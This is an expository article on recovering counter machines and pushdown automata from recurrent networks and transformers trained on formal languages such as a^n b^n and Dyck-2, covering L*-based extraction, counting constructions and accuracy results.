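# Recovering counter and stack machines from neural networks trained on non-regular languages

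## Languages that need counting or nesting, and the machines that recognise them

A formal language is a set of strings over a finite alphabet. A recogniser for the language is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts it exactly when it belongs to the set. A language is non-regular if no machine with a finite number of states can recognise it. Balanced brackets are a familiar example. Since the 1990s researchers have trained neural networks on strings from non-regular languages, and the trained networks often behave as if they had a counter or a stack. Extraction is the attempt to build, from a trained network, an explicit automaton or grammar that reproduces what the network does.

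Researchers recover these machines from neural networks to make the networks easier to inspect. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) argue that explanations of single predictions do little to characterise a model as a whole, whereas an engineer can reason about a symbolic surrogate that accepts the same language. A finite automaton is an adequate surrogate when inputs have no recursive structure, but not for arithmetic expressions or program syntax, which nest. Most of the work has studied recurrent networks, which read a string step by step as an automaton does, though da Silva and Yovine now extract grammars from transformers as well.

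### The test languages

The simplest non-regular test language is a^n b^n, which consists of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. It contains `ab`, `aabb` and `aaabbb`, but not `aab` or `abab`. Adding a third block of equal length gives a^n b^n c^n, which contains strings such as `aabbcc`.

Dyck-1 is the language of correctly nested brackets of a single kind. A short grammar generates it: a string is either empty, another such string enclosed in brackets, or two such strings side by side. Membership can also be tested with a running total that goes up by 1 at each opening bracket and down by 1 at each closing bracket. A string belongs to Dyck-1 if its total never falls below zero and ends at zero. For `(())()` the totals are 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0, so the string belongs. The total for `())(` also ends at zero, but it drops to −1 at the third symbol, so the string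 does not belong. In a^n b^n the count rises once and then falls once, while in Dyck-1 it may change direction any number of times. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) calls this harder task "dynamic counting". A network's success on a^n b^n does not show that it can do dynamic counting.

A count is no longer enough for Dyck-2, which has two kinds of bracket, because each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. `([])[]` is correctly nested, but `([)]` is not, even though its round brackets balance and so do its square ones. Adding more kinds of bracket introduces nothing essentially new. Suzgun and colleagues translate each of k kinds into a block of about log₂ k round and square brackets, which turns any Dyck-k string into a deeper Dyck-2 string. With four kinds, for instance, the third opening bracket becomes `[(` and its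 partner becomes `)]`. Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that every context-free language (roughly, every language with a grammar of the kind just given for Dyck-1) can be obtained from some Dyck language by intersecting it with a regular language and then replacing symbols.

Shuffles of Dyck-1 languages fall between Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, because they require more counting than Dyck-1 but no stack. Shuffling two strings means interleaving them in every way that keeps each string's own order, so `ab` and `cd` yield `abcd`, `acbd`, `acdb`, `cabd`, `cadb` and `cdab`. Shuffle-2 interleaves a Dyck-1 string in round brackets with a Dyck-1 string in square brackets. It therefore contains every string of Dyck-2, as well as strings such as `([)]`. After the prefix `([`, Shuffle-2 allows either closing bracket, whereas Dyck-2 allows only `]`. A machine can recognise a shuffle with one counter for each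 kind of bracket. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) reports experiments on Dyck-1 and on shuffles of two, four, six and eight Dyck-1 languages.

### Finite automata and their shortage of states

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, including a start state and some accepting states, and a transition function that determines the next state from the current state and the symbol just read. It accepts a string if it ends in an accepting state. Its only memory of what it has read is its current state.

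A finite automaton can recognise a^n b^n if n has an upper limit. For a limit of 2, it needs five states: "nothing read", "one a", "two a's", "one b still needed" and "no b needed", plus a reject state for strings that can no longer be accepted. On `aabb`, it moves from "nothing read" through "one a", "two a's" and "one b still needed" to "no b needed", which is an accepting state. On `aaabbb`, the third a sends it to the reject state.

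A finite automaton cannot recognise a^n b^n when n has no upper limit. Suppose an automaton were in the same state after i a's as after j a's, with i and j different. If i b's follow in both cases, it must end in the same state both times, and so accept both strings or reject both. But the first string is in the language and the second is not. Each number of a's therefore needs its own state, so the automaton would need infinitely many states. In general, two prefixes cannot share a state if adding the same continuation to both produces one string in the language and one outside it.

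The same principle gives the exact size of the machine for the truncated language, a^n b^n with n at most N. While reading the a's, the automaton has to distinguish every count from 0 to N, which takes N + 1 states. Once the b's begin, it only has to track how many more are needed, from 0 to N − 1, which takes another N states. No two of these states can be merged, so the total is 2N + 1, plus a reject state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained a network on a^n b^n with n up to 100 and found it correct up to n = 256. For N = 256, an automaton with 513 states and a reject state could reproduce that behaviour but would explain very little, because nothing in its transition table shows that the 200th and 201st states are two values of one quantity.

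Limiting the nesting depth likewise makes Dyck-1, the language of balanced brackets of one type, regular. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) uses a for the opening bracket and b for the closing one, so depth 1 is (ab)\*, any number of repetitions of `ab`, and depth 2 is (a(ab)\*b)\*. An automaton for depth d needs d + 1 states and a reject state. Every finite set of training strings has some greatest depth, so in any experiment a finite automaton can always account for the training strings.

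### Counter machines

A counter machine is a finite automaton with one or more integer counters. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (Merrill, 2020) defines the general version. Each step depends only on the input symbol, the current state and which counters are zero. These determine the next state and whether each counter is reset to zero or has a fixed integer added to it. Acceptance depends on the final state and which counters are zero at the end.

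Weiss and colleagues use a simplified version in which the symbol alone decides what happens to a counter, and the only choices are to add 1, subtract 1, reset or do nothing. Their machine for a^n b^n, with n at least 1, has one counter and three states: q_a while it reads a's, q_b once b's have begun, and q_r, a reject state it never leaves. Each a adds 1 and each b subtracts 1. The machine accepts if it finishes in q_b with the counter at zero. Here it reads `aabb` and then `aaba`:

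```
(q_a, 0) –a→ (q_a, 1) –a→ (q_a, 2) –b→ (q_b, 1) –b→ (q_b, 0)   accept
(q_a, 0) –a→ (q_a, 1) –a→ (q_a, 2) –b→ (q_b, 1) –a→ (q_r, 2)   reject
```

Three states and a counter thus do the work of the 513 states, and do it for every n.

A second counter extends the method to a^n b^n c^n. Each a raises the first counter, each b lowers the first and raises the second, and each c lowers the second. On `aabbcc` the counters go through the values (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (1,1), (0,2), (0,1), (0,0). The machine uses its states to check that the letters come in the right order.

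Simplified machines recognise fewer languages than general ones. A general machine recognises a^m b^(2m), twice as many b's as a's, by adding 2 for each a and subtracting 1 for each b. Merrill proves that no simplified machine can recognise this language. Because its counters change in steps of one, and each change depends only on the input symbol, a zero test can compare the number of a's with the number of b's but not with half that number.

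Much of the theory of learning such machines concerns a narrower device, the deterministic one-counter automaton. Mathew, Penelle and Sreejith (2025), in *Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time*, define it as a finite automaton with a single counter that never goes below zero. Each symbol can change the counter by at most one or reset it. Such an automaton can recognise a^n b^n and Dyck-1.

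### What counting cannot do

Formal language theory usually ranks languages by the Chomsky hierarchy, in which every regular language is context-free and every context-free language is context-sensitive. Counter machines do not fit into this hierarchy. They recognise a^n b^n c^n, which is context-sensitive but not context-free, yet they fail on some context-free languages. The standard example is the language of palindromes with a marked centre, which consist of a string of a's and b's, then x, then the same string reversed, as in `abxba`.

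Weiss and colleagues count configurations to prove that simplified counter machines cannot recognise palindromes of a's and b's with an x in the middle. A configuration is a state together with the values of the counters. After n symbols, each counter lies between −n and n, so a machine with k counters and |Q| states can be in at most |Q| · (2n + 1)^k configurations, while there are 2^n strings of a's and b's of that length. With three states and one counter, for example, there are at most 3 · 13 = 39 configurations after six symbols but 64 strings, so two of the strings must leave the machine in the same configuration. If each is then followed by x and the reverse of the first string, the machine accepts both results or rejects both, although only one is a palindrome. Adding states or counters only increases the length at which this must happen, because 2^n eventually exceeds any polynomial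 in n.

The same argument applies to Dyck-2, with opening round and square brackets in place of a and b, because each sequence of opening brackets requires a different sequence of closing brackets. This is why Dyck-2 serves as the dividing line between counting and keeping a stack.

All of this holds for machines that work in real time, taking one step per input symbol. Without that limit, two counters can simulate any computer. Recurrent networks, as ordinarily used, meet this condition because they also make one update per symbol. Merrill also warns against treating correct recognition as evidence of understanding. One counter is enough to check that a logical expression in prefix notation is well formed, but no real-time counter machine can determine which of these expressions are true.

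### Stacks, hidden and visible

A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack, an unbounded pile of symbols of which it can read and change only the top. For Dyck-2 it pushes each opening bracket and, at each closing bracket, pops the top if the two match. On `([])` it goes as follows:

```
read (    stack: (
read [    stack: ( [
read ]    stack: (
read )    stack: empty    accept
```

A pushdown automaton that checks bracket matching rejects `([)]` at the third symbol, because `)` does not match the `[` on top of the stack. A stack that can hold only one kind of symbol stores no information except its height, so a one-counter automaton is a pushdown automaton with a single stack symbol. A machine with more than one counter can recognise a^n b^n c^n, which a pushdown automaton with its one stack cannot.

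An ordinary pushdown automaton may push on a symbol at one point in the string and pop on the same symbol at another. *Visibly Pushdown Languages* (Alur and Madhusudan, 2005) prevents this by dividing the alphabet in advance into symbols that always push, symbols that always pop and symbols that leave the stack alone. A language is visibly pushdown if some automaton can recognise it under such a division. For example, a^n b^n is visibly pushdown, with a as a pushing symbol and b as a popping one. On `aabb`, the automaton can push a special marker for the first a and a plain one for the second. The first b then pops the plain marker, and the second b pops the special one, which takes the automaton to an accepting state.

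Under the same division, b^n a^n does not qualify. The language of all strings with equally many a's and b's fails under every division, because a would have to be an opening symbol in `ab` and a closing symbol in `ba`. Dyck-2 qualifies. Alur and Madhusudan show that the restricted class keeps many of the useful properties of regular languages. It is closed under union, intersection and complement, and an algorithm can decide whether one language in the class contains another, which no algorithm can do for context-free languages in general. This helps with extraction because an algorithm can compare the extracted machine with the grammar the network was supposed to learn.

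### The networks

A recurrent network keeps a vector of numbers called its state. After reading the t-th symbol, encoded as a vector x_t, it computes a new state h_t from x_t and the previous state h_{t-1}. Adding a classifier that maps the final state to accept or reject turns the network into a recogniser. Suzgun and colleagues instead trained their networks to predict, at every position, the set of symbols that could come next, and counted a string as accepted only if every prediction was right.

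In the equations below, which follow Weiss and colleagues, training sets the matrices W and U and the vectors b. The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The simple recurrent network has a single equation:

```
h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b)
```

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, adds two gates, vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of something passes through:

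```
z_t = σ(W^z x_t + U^z h_{t−1} + b^z)
r_t = σ(W^r x_t + U^r h_{t−1} + b^r)
h̃_t = tanh(W^h x_t + U^h (r_t ∘ h_{t−1}) + b^h)
h_t = z_t ∘ h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) ∘ h̃_t
```

Here h̃_t is a proposal for the new state. The gate r_t sets how much of the old state goes into the proposal, and z_t sets how much of the old state is kept in the new state. Because the new state is a weighted average of the old state and the proposal, its entries stay between −1 and 1.

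The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, has three gates and a second vector, the cell state c_t:

```
forget gate:     f_t = σ(W^f x_t + U^f h_{t−1} + b^f)
input gate:      i_t = σ(W^i x_t + U^i h_{t−1} + b^i)
output gate:     o_t = σ(W^o x_t + U^o h_{t−1} + b^o)
proposal:        c̃_t = tanh(W^c x_t + U^c h_{t−1} + b^c)
new cell state:  c_t = f_t ∘ c_{t−1} + i_t ∘ c̃_t
new state:       h_t = o_t ∘ tanh(c_t)
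```

The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old cell state remains, the input gate i_t sets how much of the proposal c̃_t is added, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the result appears in h_t, which the classifier and the next step's gates receive. Unlike in the GRU, the two weights in the sum for c_t are independent of each other, so the network can keep all of the old value and still add to it, and an entry of the cell state can grow well past 1. With suitable gate values, such an entry can act as a counter.

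### Extraction by asking questions

Much of the work on extraction builds on L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning a finite automaton from a teacher. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given string is in the language. In an equivalence query, it proposes an automaton, and if the automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string on which it errs. In the version in the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, the learner keeps a list of access words, each leading to a different state, and a list of test words, which are appended to access words to tell their states apart. It extends every access word by every letter, then uses membership queries to check whether the extended word followed by each test word is in the language. If the answers differ from those for every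 existing access word, the extended word becomes a new access word. When there are no more to add, the learner builds an automaton from the lists and proposes it. Each counterexample yields at least one further state, so L\* needs at most m equivalence queries for a language whose smallest automaton has m states.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained network as the teacher. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are hard because nobody can compare an automaton with a network on infinitely many strings. Instead, they divided the network's state space into finitely many regions, treated the regions as the states of a second automaton, and looked for strings on which the two automata disagreed. Running the network on such a string shows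 which automaton is wrong. If it is the learner's, the string is a counterexample, and if it is the second, the division into regions is made finer. Every counterexample is genuine, but agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network.

Weiss and colleagues also tried the method on a non-regular language, balanced round brackets with letters in between. They used a GRU and an LSTM that had each reached 100 per cent accuracy on about 44,600 training strings with nesting up to depth 11. Within a limit of 400 seconds, they extracted a series of automata from each network, each correct for brackets up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. Both series reached depth 8. When they looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the series stopped at depth 2 for the GRU and 3 for the LSTM. The search also found an unbalanced string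 that the GRU wrongly accepted, which shows that extraction recovers the language the network accepts, and this may differ from the language it was trained to recognise.

With a longer time limit, L\* would have produced automata that handle deeper nesting, but never one that recognises balanced brackets of every depth, because it can only propose finite automata. Recognising every depth requires a learner that can propose machines with a counter or a stack. Learning algorithms for one-counter automata exist, and several require the teacher to report the counter's value as well.

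## Deciding which machine a network could contain

L\* can only produce finite automata, and an algorithm for one-counter automata cannot produce a stack machine. Anyone extracting a machine therefore has to choose its class first. The network's architecture narrows the choice, because its state-update equations limit how much the state can record.

In the 1990s Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a simple recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine, a result that doesn't rule out any machine. Weiss and colleagues object, in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, that the proof needs numbers of unlimited precision and lets the network keep computing after the input has ended. The proof stores a stack in the digits of a number g and pushes a zero by replacing g with g/4 + 1/4, so about 15 pushes fill a 32-bit number. Networks in ordinary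 use have limited precision and take one step per symbol, and under those conditions the architectures differ in what they can do.

### How an LSTM or a ReLU network counts

For a single entry of the cell state, the LSTM's update is c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · c̃_t. Weiss and colleagues point out that suitable values of the two gates and the proposal turn this sum into the operations of a counter:

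| Operation | Forget gate f_t | Input gate i_t | Proposal c̃_t | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count up | 1 | 1 | 1 | c_{t−1} + 1 |
| Count down | 1 | 1 | −1 | c_{t−1} − 1 |
| Hold | 1 | 0 | any | c_{t−1} |
| Reset | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |

These values are easy to produce. Suppose both gates have a bias of 10 and do not depend on the input, so that each equals σ(10), or about 0.99995, and the proposal is tanh(5), about 0.9999, on an a and tanh(−5), about −0.9999, on a b. On `aabb` the entry then takes values very close to 1, 2, 1 and 0. A gate this close to 0 or 1 is saturated. Training only has to make the input to σ or tanh large, and increasing it further barely changes the output, so the solution is stable. The small error left at each step, called drift, accumulates over long strings.

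The network must also be able to test the counter. The LSTM's output is h_t = o_t ∘ tanh(c_t), and tanh(c_t) is zero only when c_t is, so with the output gate open both the classifier and the next step's gates can detect a zero. Comparing two large counters is unreliable because tanh(5) and tanh(6) are almost equal, so it is better to keep the difference between the two counts in one cell. LSTM variants that save parameters by setting i_t = 1 − f_t cannot implement the counter, because they cannot keep the old value in full while adding to it.

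An LSTM with k cells used in this way can do whatever a simplified machine with k counters can. In a simplified machine, the symbol alone determines each step.

A simple recurrent network can count as well if the function max(0, x), known as ReLU, replaces tanh:

```
h_t = max(0, W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b)
```

ReLU has no upper limit, but it cannot output a negative number. If a single entry rose at each opening bracket and fell at each closing one, it would end `())` at 0 instead of −1, and the string would look balanced. Weiss and colleagues therefore give each counter two entries, one that rises at every increment and another that rises at every decrement. After `())` the entries are 1 and 2, and their difference is the true count, −1. The zero test compares this difference with 0. Recurrent networks with ReLU are hard to train because their gradients tend to explode.

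### Why the tanh network and the GRU run out of room

Each entry of a tanh network lies between −1 and 1, so it can count only by taking small steps. The simplest arrangement is h_t = tanh(h_{t−1} + w), with w = 0.01 for each a. The first few steps are nearly equal, but then tanh begins to shrink them, and the entry levels off at about 0.305, where tanh removes the 0.01 that each further a adds. After several dozen a's, consecutive counts are barely distinguishable. Training can produce a smaller w that keeps counts distinguishable for the lengths in the training set, but the same problem will return on longer strings.

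A GRU has difficulty counting because it averages its old value with a proposed new one. It keeps all of the old value only when the gate z_t is 1, and then it adds nothing. To count, it has to hold z_t and the proposal h̃_t at exact intermediate values, where every small error matters. Weiss and colleagues consider counting by halving an entry at each symbol, with z_t = 1/2 and h̃_t = 0. No gate value can double the entry again, so counting down would need a second entry, and limited precision caps the number of halvings. They conclude that the GRU and the simple RNN with a squashing activation are both finite-state, though either may count up to some bound. The LSTMs and GRUs they trained differed as this argument predicts.

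### What "saturated" assumes

Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, generalizes the argument by multiplying every weight and bias of a network by N and letting N grow without limit. Each σ then tends to 0 or 1 and each tanh to −1 or 1, leaving a discrete machine called the saturated network. Its memory is the number of different values its state can have after n symbols.

- In a tanh network with k entries, each entry is −1 or 1, which gives at most 2^k states.
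- In a GRU, z_t is 0 or 1, so each entry either stays as it was or becomes −1 or 1. An entry that starts at 0 has three possible values, which gives at most 3^k states.
- In an LSTM, each cell becomes a · c_{t−1} + b, where a is 0 or 1 and b is −1, 0 or 1. Every step adds at most two new values to the range, so k cells have at most (2n + 1)^k states after n symbols.

Only the last number grows with the length of the string. Merrill derives this hierarchy of the languages that saturated networks recognise:

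```
regular languages = tanh network = GRU
                  ⊂ simplified counter languages
                  ⊆ LSTM
                  ⊆ real-time languages with memory of order log n bits
```

Real networks have finite weights, and they can learn solutions that disappear in the limit. Merrill trained all three architectures, with just two hidden units each, to predict the next symbol of a^n b^n c for n from 5 to 1,000, and tested them on n from 2,000 to 2,200. All three reached at least 99.9 per cent accuracy, including the two that are finite-state in theory. Merrill then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the networks' states. The LSTM stayed at 99.9 per cent, while the tanh network fell to 49.9 per cent and the GRU to 53.9 per cent.

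This conflicts with the failures Weiss and colleagues report for GRUs. Merrill suspects the training task explains the difference, since predicting every next symbol gives a network much more guidance than a single accept-or-reject label at the end of a long string. For extraction, the hierarchy is best read as a claim about robust solutions. A GRU may well contain a counter that works over thousands of symbols but is hard to read and easily disturbed.

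An LSTM can also recognise some languages that are above the simplified machine in the hierarchy. Its gates depend on h_{t−1} as well as on the symbol, so the same symbol can change a counter at one step and leave it unchanged at the next. Adding 1 at each a and subtracting 1 at every second b is enough to recognise a^m b^(2m), which no simplified machine can recognise. In the 2020 paper on counter automata, Merrill proves that steps of one are enough to recognise any language a general counter machine can, provided that the step may depend on the state and the zero tests.

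Saturated LSTMs can also test whether a counter is at most, for example, 5, while a counter machine can test only whether it is zero. This does not let them recognize more languages, because a counter machine can count in blocks, storing the number of complete blocks in its counter and the remainder in its state. A learner for LSTMs can therefore use only steps of one and zero tests, but it should not assume that the symbol alone determines the step.

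### Counters that cannot react to their own value

Two networks can have equally large memories and still differ in whether a counter's value can affect how it is updated. *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) compares the LSTM with the quasi-recurrent network (QRNN), a faster relative whose gates depend on the last few input symbols instead of on the previous hidden state, h_{t−1}. When saturated, both have memory of order log n bits for inputs of length n, but a single QRNN layer cannot change how it updates its counter when the count reaches zero.

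The difference shows in the language of strings that begin with a^n b^n, for some n ≥ 1, and continue in any way. It contains `aabbabab` but not `aababbab`, although both strings have four a's and four b's and end in `ab`. If each counter update depends only on the current symbol, the additions come to the same total in both strings. A reset on either letter erases the counter's earlier value, and the shared ending then leaves the counter at the same value in both. The network therefore ends in the same state on both strings, and no classifier can separate them. Longer blocks of a's and b's extend the argument to gates that depend on several recent symbols. An LSTM, however, can detect the zero after `aabb` and store that fact in another cell.

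Merrill and colleagues express the same weakness in terms of weighted finite automata, which multiply the numbers on the transitions along each path that reads a string, then add up the results. A saturated QRNN's counters are all sums of this kind. Neither these automata nor the QRNN's counters can compute the number of a's minus the number of b's with negative results replaced by 0. On a^i b^j, this function equals the larger of i − j and 0. Its values form a triangular table, with a row for each i and a column for each j, whose rank grows without limit, but an automaton with d states can only produce a table of rank d or less. An LSTM can compute the function by closing its input gate whenever it reads a b while the counter is at zero.

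The corrected experiments used networks trained on strings of length 64. On the language of strings that begin with a^n b^n, the LSTM and a two-layer QRNN reached similar accuracy at every length tested, while the one-layer QRNN did worse even with a stronger classifier. A second layer helps because it can read the first layer's counter.

The distinction has become more relevant with state space models such as Mamba, recent recurrent networks built for fast training. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, write one layer as

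```
h_t = A(x_t) ∘ h_{t−1} + B(x_t)
```

With A = 1 and B = ±1, this is a counter, and again its steps cannot depend on its value within the layer. They prove that such models can handle languages that need unbounded counting, but that a model whose gate A is never negative, as in Mamba, cannot recognise at every length whether a string contains an even number of 1s. A two-state automaton can do this, so a network that can contain an unbounded counter may still be unable to imitate one of the smallest finite automata.

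### Two kinds of bracket

Counting configurations rules out saturated LSTMs for Dyck-2, just as it rules out counter machines. A saturated LSTM with three cells and three output gates has at most 8(2n + 1)³ configurations after n symbols. For n = 19, that is 474,552, fewer than the 524,288 possible sequences of 19 opening brackets of two kinds.

Packing the whole stack into one cell does not help. If the cell held a binary number with one digit per open bracket, each push would have to double it, but an LSTM step can add at most 1 to the cell.

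*RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) studies Dyck-(k,m), the correctly nested strings over k kinds of bracket with at most m open at once. It gives every hidden unit a fixed number of bits, p, which is stricter than letting a counter grow with the string. Every network is then finite-state, and the question becomes how many units it needs.

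A finite automaton for Dyck-(k,m) has one state for every possible stack of open brackets, and a reject state. For k = 2 and m = 10, the number of stacks is

```
1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^10 = 2^11 − 1 = 2,047
```

The standard way to build an automaton into a network uses about one hidden unit per state. Hewitt and colleagues construct an LSTM with 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m units, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here m = 10 and k = 2, so the LSTM has 3 · 10 · 1 − 10 = 20 units.

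Their LSTM divides the cell state into m slots, with the bottom of the stack in the first slot. On an opening bracket, the input gate opens only at the first empty slot and the forget gate preserves the rest. On a closing bracket, the forget gate erases the top slot. The output gate hides everything below the top, so h_t shows only the bracket that must close next. With three slots, `([])` goes like this:

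```
read (    slots: (  –  –    h_t shows (
read [    slots: (  [  –    h_t shows [
read ]    slots: (  –  –    h_t shows (
read )    slots: –  –  –    h_t shows nothing
```

For two kinds of bracket, each slot takes two units. A simple recurrent network needs twice as many units in total, 6m⌈log₂ k⌉ − 2m, or 40 in the example. It has only one matrix, U, for shifting the stack, so it computes one version of the stack for a push and another for a pop, and the input symbol zeroes out the wrong one.

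No method can use much less memory. There are k^m stacks of full depth, and the network must be in a different state for each because each requires a different ending. A network with d units of p bits has at most 2^(dp) states, so d must be at least (m log₂ k)/p. The network therefore needs memory on the order of m log k.

These statements concern what networks can represent, but Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs of the predicted sizes on languages with up to 128 kinds of bracket and depth limits of 3 and 5. After 20 million symbols of training, the networks' error in choosing the closing bracket was below 10⁻⁴ on test strings longer than any in training. Training on the larger languages covered only a small fraction of the possible stacks, so the networks could not have learned the states one by one. This is a good reason to look for a depth-limited pushdown automaton in such a network,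 even though a large enough finite automaton would accept the same strings.

### Transformers count by averaging

A transformer does not carry a state from one symbol to the next. It processes all positions together in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position a weighted average of vectors from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, showed how averaging can replace a counter. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, set out a two-layer version for Dyck-1:

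1. Represent each opening bracket by +1 and each closing bracket by −1.
2. At position i, average these numbers over positions 1 to i with equal weights. The result is B_i/i, where B_i is the number of brackets still open.
3. Compute E_i = max(0, −B_i/i), which is positive only if the total has fallen below zero.
4. In the second layer, average E_1 to E_i to obtain t_i.
5. Accept if t_n and B_n/n are both zero at the last position, n.

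The string `())(` has equally many brackets of each sort, but the construction rejects it because t_4 is not zero:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
| B_i/i | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| E_i | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| t_i | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/12 |

Dividing by i does not change the sign of the count, so both tests still work. But on a string of length n, B_n/n can be as small as 1/n without being zero, and t_n as small as 1/n², so a network with a fixed threshold for "zero" works only up to some length. Bhattamishra and colleagues calculate that this length can grow exponentially with the number of bits. A separate pair of entries for each kind of bracket extends the method to shuffles.

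They also trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and found that the intermediate values correlated strongly with those of the construction. How well the networks generalised to longer strings depended on how they received position information. On Shuffle-2 strings of 101 to 150 symbols, a transformer with backward-only attention and no other position information scored 93.0 per cent. The score fell to 63.3 per cent with absolute position encodings and 3.8 per cent with relative ones, while an LSTM scored 100 per cent. Someone searching a transformer for a counter should therefore look for depth divided by position, since a search for a quantity that changes in equal steps would miss it.

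*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proves strong limits on transformers' ability to recognize Dyck-2 without a depth limit. With a depth limit, transformers can recognize it without a stack. In another construction by Yang and colleagues, the first layers mark every opening bracket that is immediately followed by its partner, along with that partner. Later layers skip the marked brackets and repeat the search, once for each level of depth. In `(())(()())`, the first round leaves `()()` and the second leaves nothing. A pushdown automaton would describe the language such a network accepts, but nothing inside the network corresponds to a push or a pop.

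### From architecture and language to a machine

The Chomsky hierarchy is a poor guide to which machine a network could contain. In the experiments in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), LSTMs solved counting tasks beyond the regular languages, while transformers failed on some regular ones. Networks with an external stack belong in a separate class because, as Merrill and colleagues show, their number of configurations can grow exponentially with string length. The table lists the machine worth looking for first, assuming the network performs well on the language.

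| Network | a^n b^n, Dyck-1 | a^n b^n c^n, shuffles | Dyck-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh network, GRU | Finite automaton, or a one-counter automaton if the network is right far beyond its training lengths | Finite automaton, or a counter machine on the same condition | Pushdown automaton with a depth limit |
| ReLU network | One-counter automaton, with the count as the difference of two entries | Counter machine, with two entries per counter | Finite automaton, correct to some depth |
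| LSTM | One-counter automaton | Counter machine with several counters | Pushdown automaton with a depth limit |
| QRNN, state space model | One-counter automaton whose steps do not depend on the count | Counter machine with the same restriction | Finite automaton, correct to some depth |
| Transformer | One-counter automaton, with the count divided by position | Counter machine, with each count divided by position | Finite automaton, correct to some depth |
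| Network with an external stack | Pushdown automaton with one stack symbol | Machine with a stack and at least one counter | Pushdown automaton |

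## Testing from outside whether a network counts or keeps a stack

A network's architecture narrows down which machine it could have learned but does not settle which one it did learn. An LSTM that does well on Dyck-2 might implement a stack of limited depth, a pair of counters, or a rule of thumb that happens to fit its training strings. The easiest way to tell these apart is to test the network on strings for which they would produce different outputs.

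Very short strings are enough. Suppose one machine keeps a stack, another keeps a counter for round brackets and a counter for square ones, and a third counts open brackets of either kind together and remembers only the outermost:

| String | Stack | One counter per kind | Overall depth plus outermost bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| `([])` | accept | accept | accept |
| `([)]` | reject | accept | reject |
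| `([))` | reject | reject | accept |

A test set of nested strings and random bracket strings will contain few strings like the last two, so all three machines would score well on it.

### What the network has to output

Some researchers train a network to accept or reject whole strings, and others train it to predict after each symbol which symbols may come next. Next-symbol prediction needs only correct strings, so researchers don't have to design incorrect ones. It is also a strict test if a string passes only when every prediction is right. A network that is right at 99.9 per cent of positions, with errors scattered at random, passes only about 90 per cent of 100-symbol strings.

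Next-symbol prediction and accept-or-reject tests probe a counter at different points. In next-symbol prediction on a^n b^n, the correct prediction doesn't depend on the count during the a's, because either another a or the first b could come next. The count matters only at the end, when the network must predict that the string stops after exactly the nth b. In Dyck-1, the correct prediction depends only on whether the depth is zero. The difficulty of an accept-or-reject test depends on which invalid strings it includes.

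String length matters when testing for either a counter or a stack, because a finite automaton needs more states for each additional count it must distinguish. If a network trained on n up to 50 is still correct at n = 1,000, it is unlikely to be relying on memorised counts.

### Counters learned, stack not learned

In a comparison that later researchers dispute, Suzgun and colleagues trained tanh networks, GRUs and LSTMs to predict the next possible symbols in Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-6 (six interleaved kinds of bracket) and Dyck-2. To discourage memorising, they gave each network one layer with only 3 hidden units for Dyck-1, 4 for Shuffle-2 and Dyck-2, and 8 for Shuffle-6. They trained the networks on 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols (30,000 for Shuffle-6), then tested them on 5,000 new strings of the same lengths and, separately, on 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 symbols. The table gives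 the median percentage of strings predicted without error over ten runs.

| Language | Network | Training strings | New strings, 2–50 | New strings, 52–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | tanh | 46.96 | 41.89 | 7.19 |
| | GRU | 100 | 100 | 84.38 |
| | LSTM | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shuffle-2 | tanh | 58.16 | 55.37 | 2.75 |
| | GRU | 99.97 | 99.93 | 93.12 |
| | LSTM | 100 | 100 | 99.35 |
| Shuffle-6 | tanh | 44.54 | 41.38 | 0.15 |
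| | GRU | 99.78 | 99.81 | 85.14 |
| | LSTM | 100 | 100 | 98.14 |
| Dyck-2 | tanh | 14.74 | 12.21 | 0.01 |
| | GRU | 28.71 | 25.08 | 0.05 |
| | LSTM | 35.82 | 31.29 | 0.20 |

On Dyck-1, nine of the ten LSTMs made no errors on the longer strings, and the tenth got one string wrong. An LSTM with one hidden unit also learned Dyck-1, and two units were enough for Shuffle-2. The GRUs did almost as well as the LSTMs on strings within the training lengths but fell further behind on longer ones, as one would expect of a counter with a limited range.

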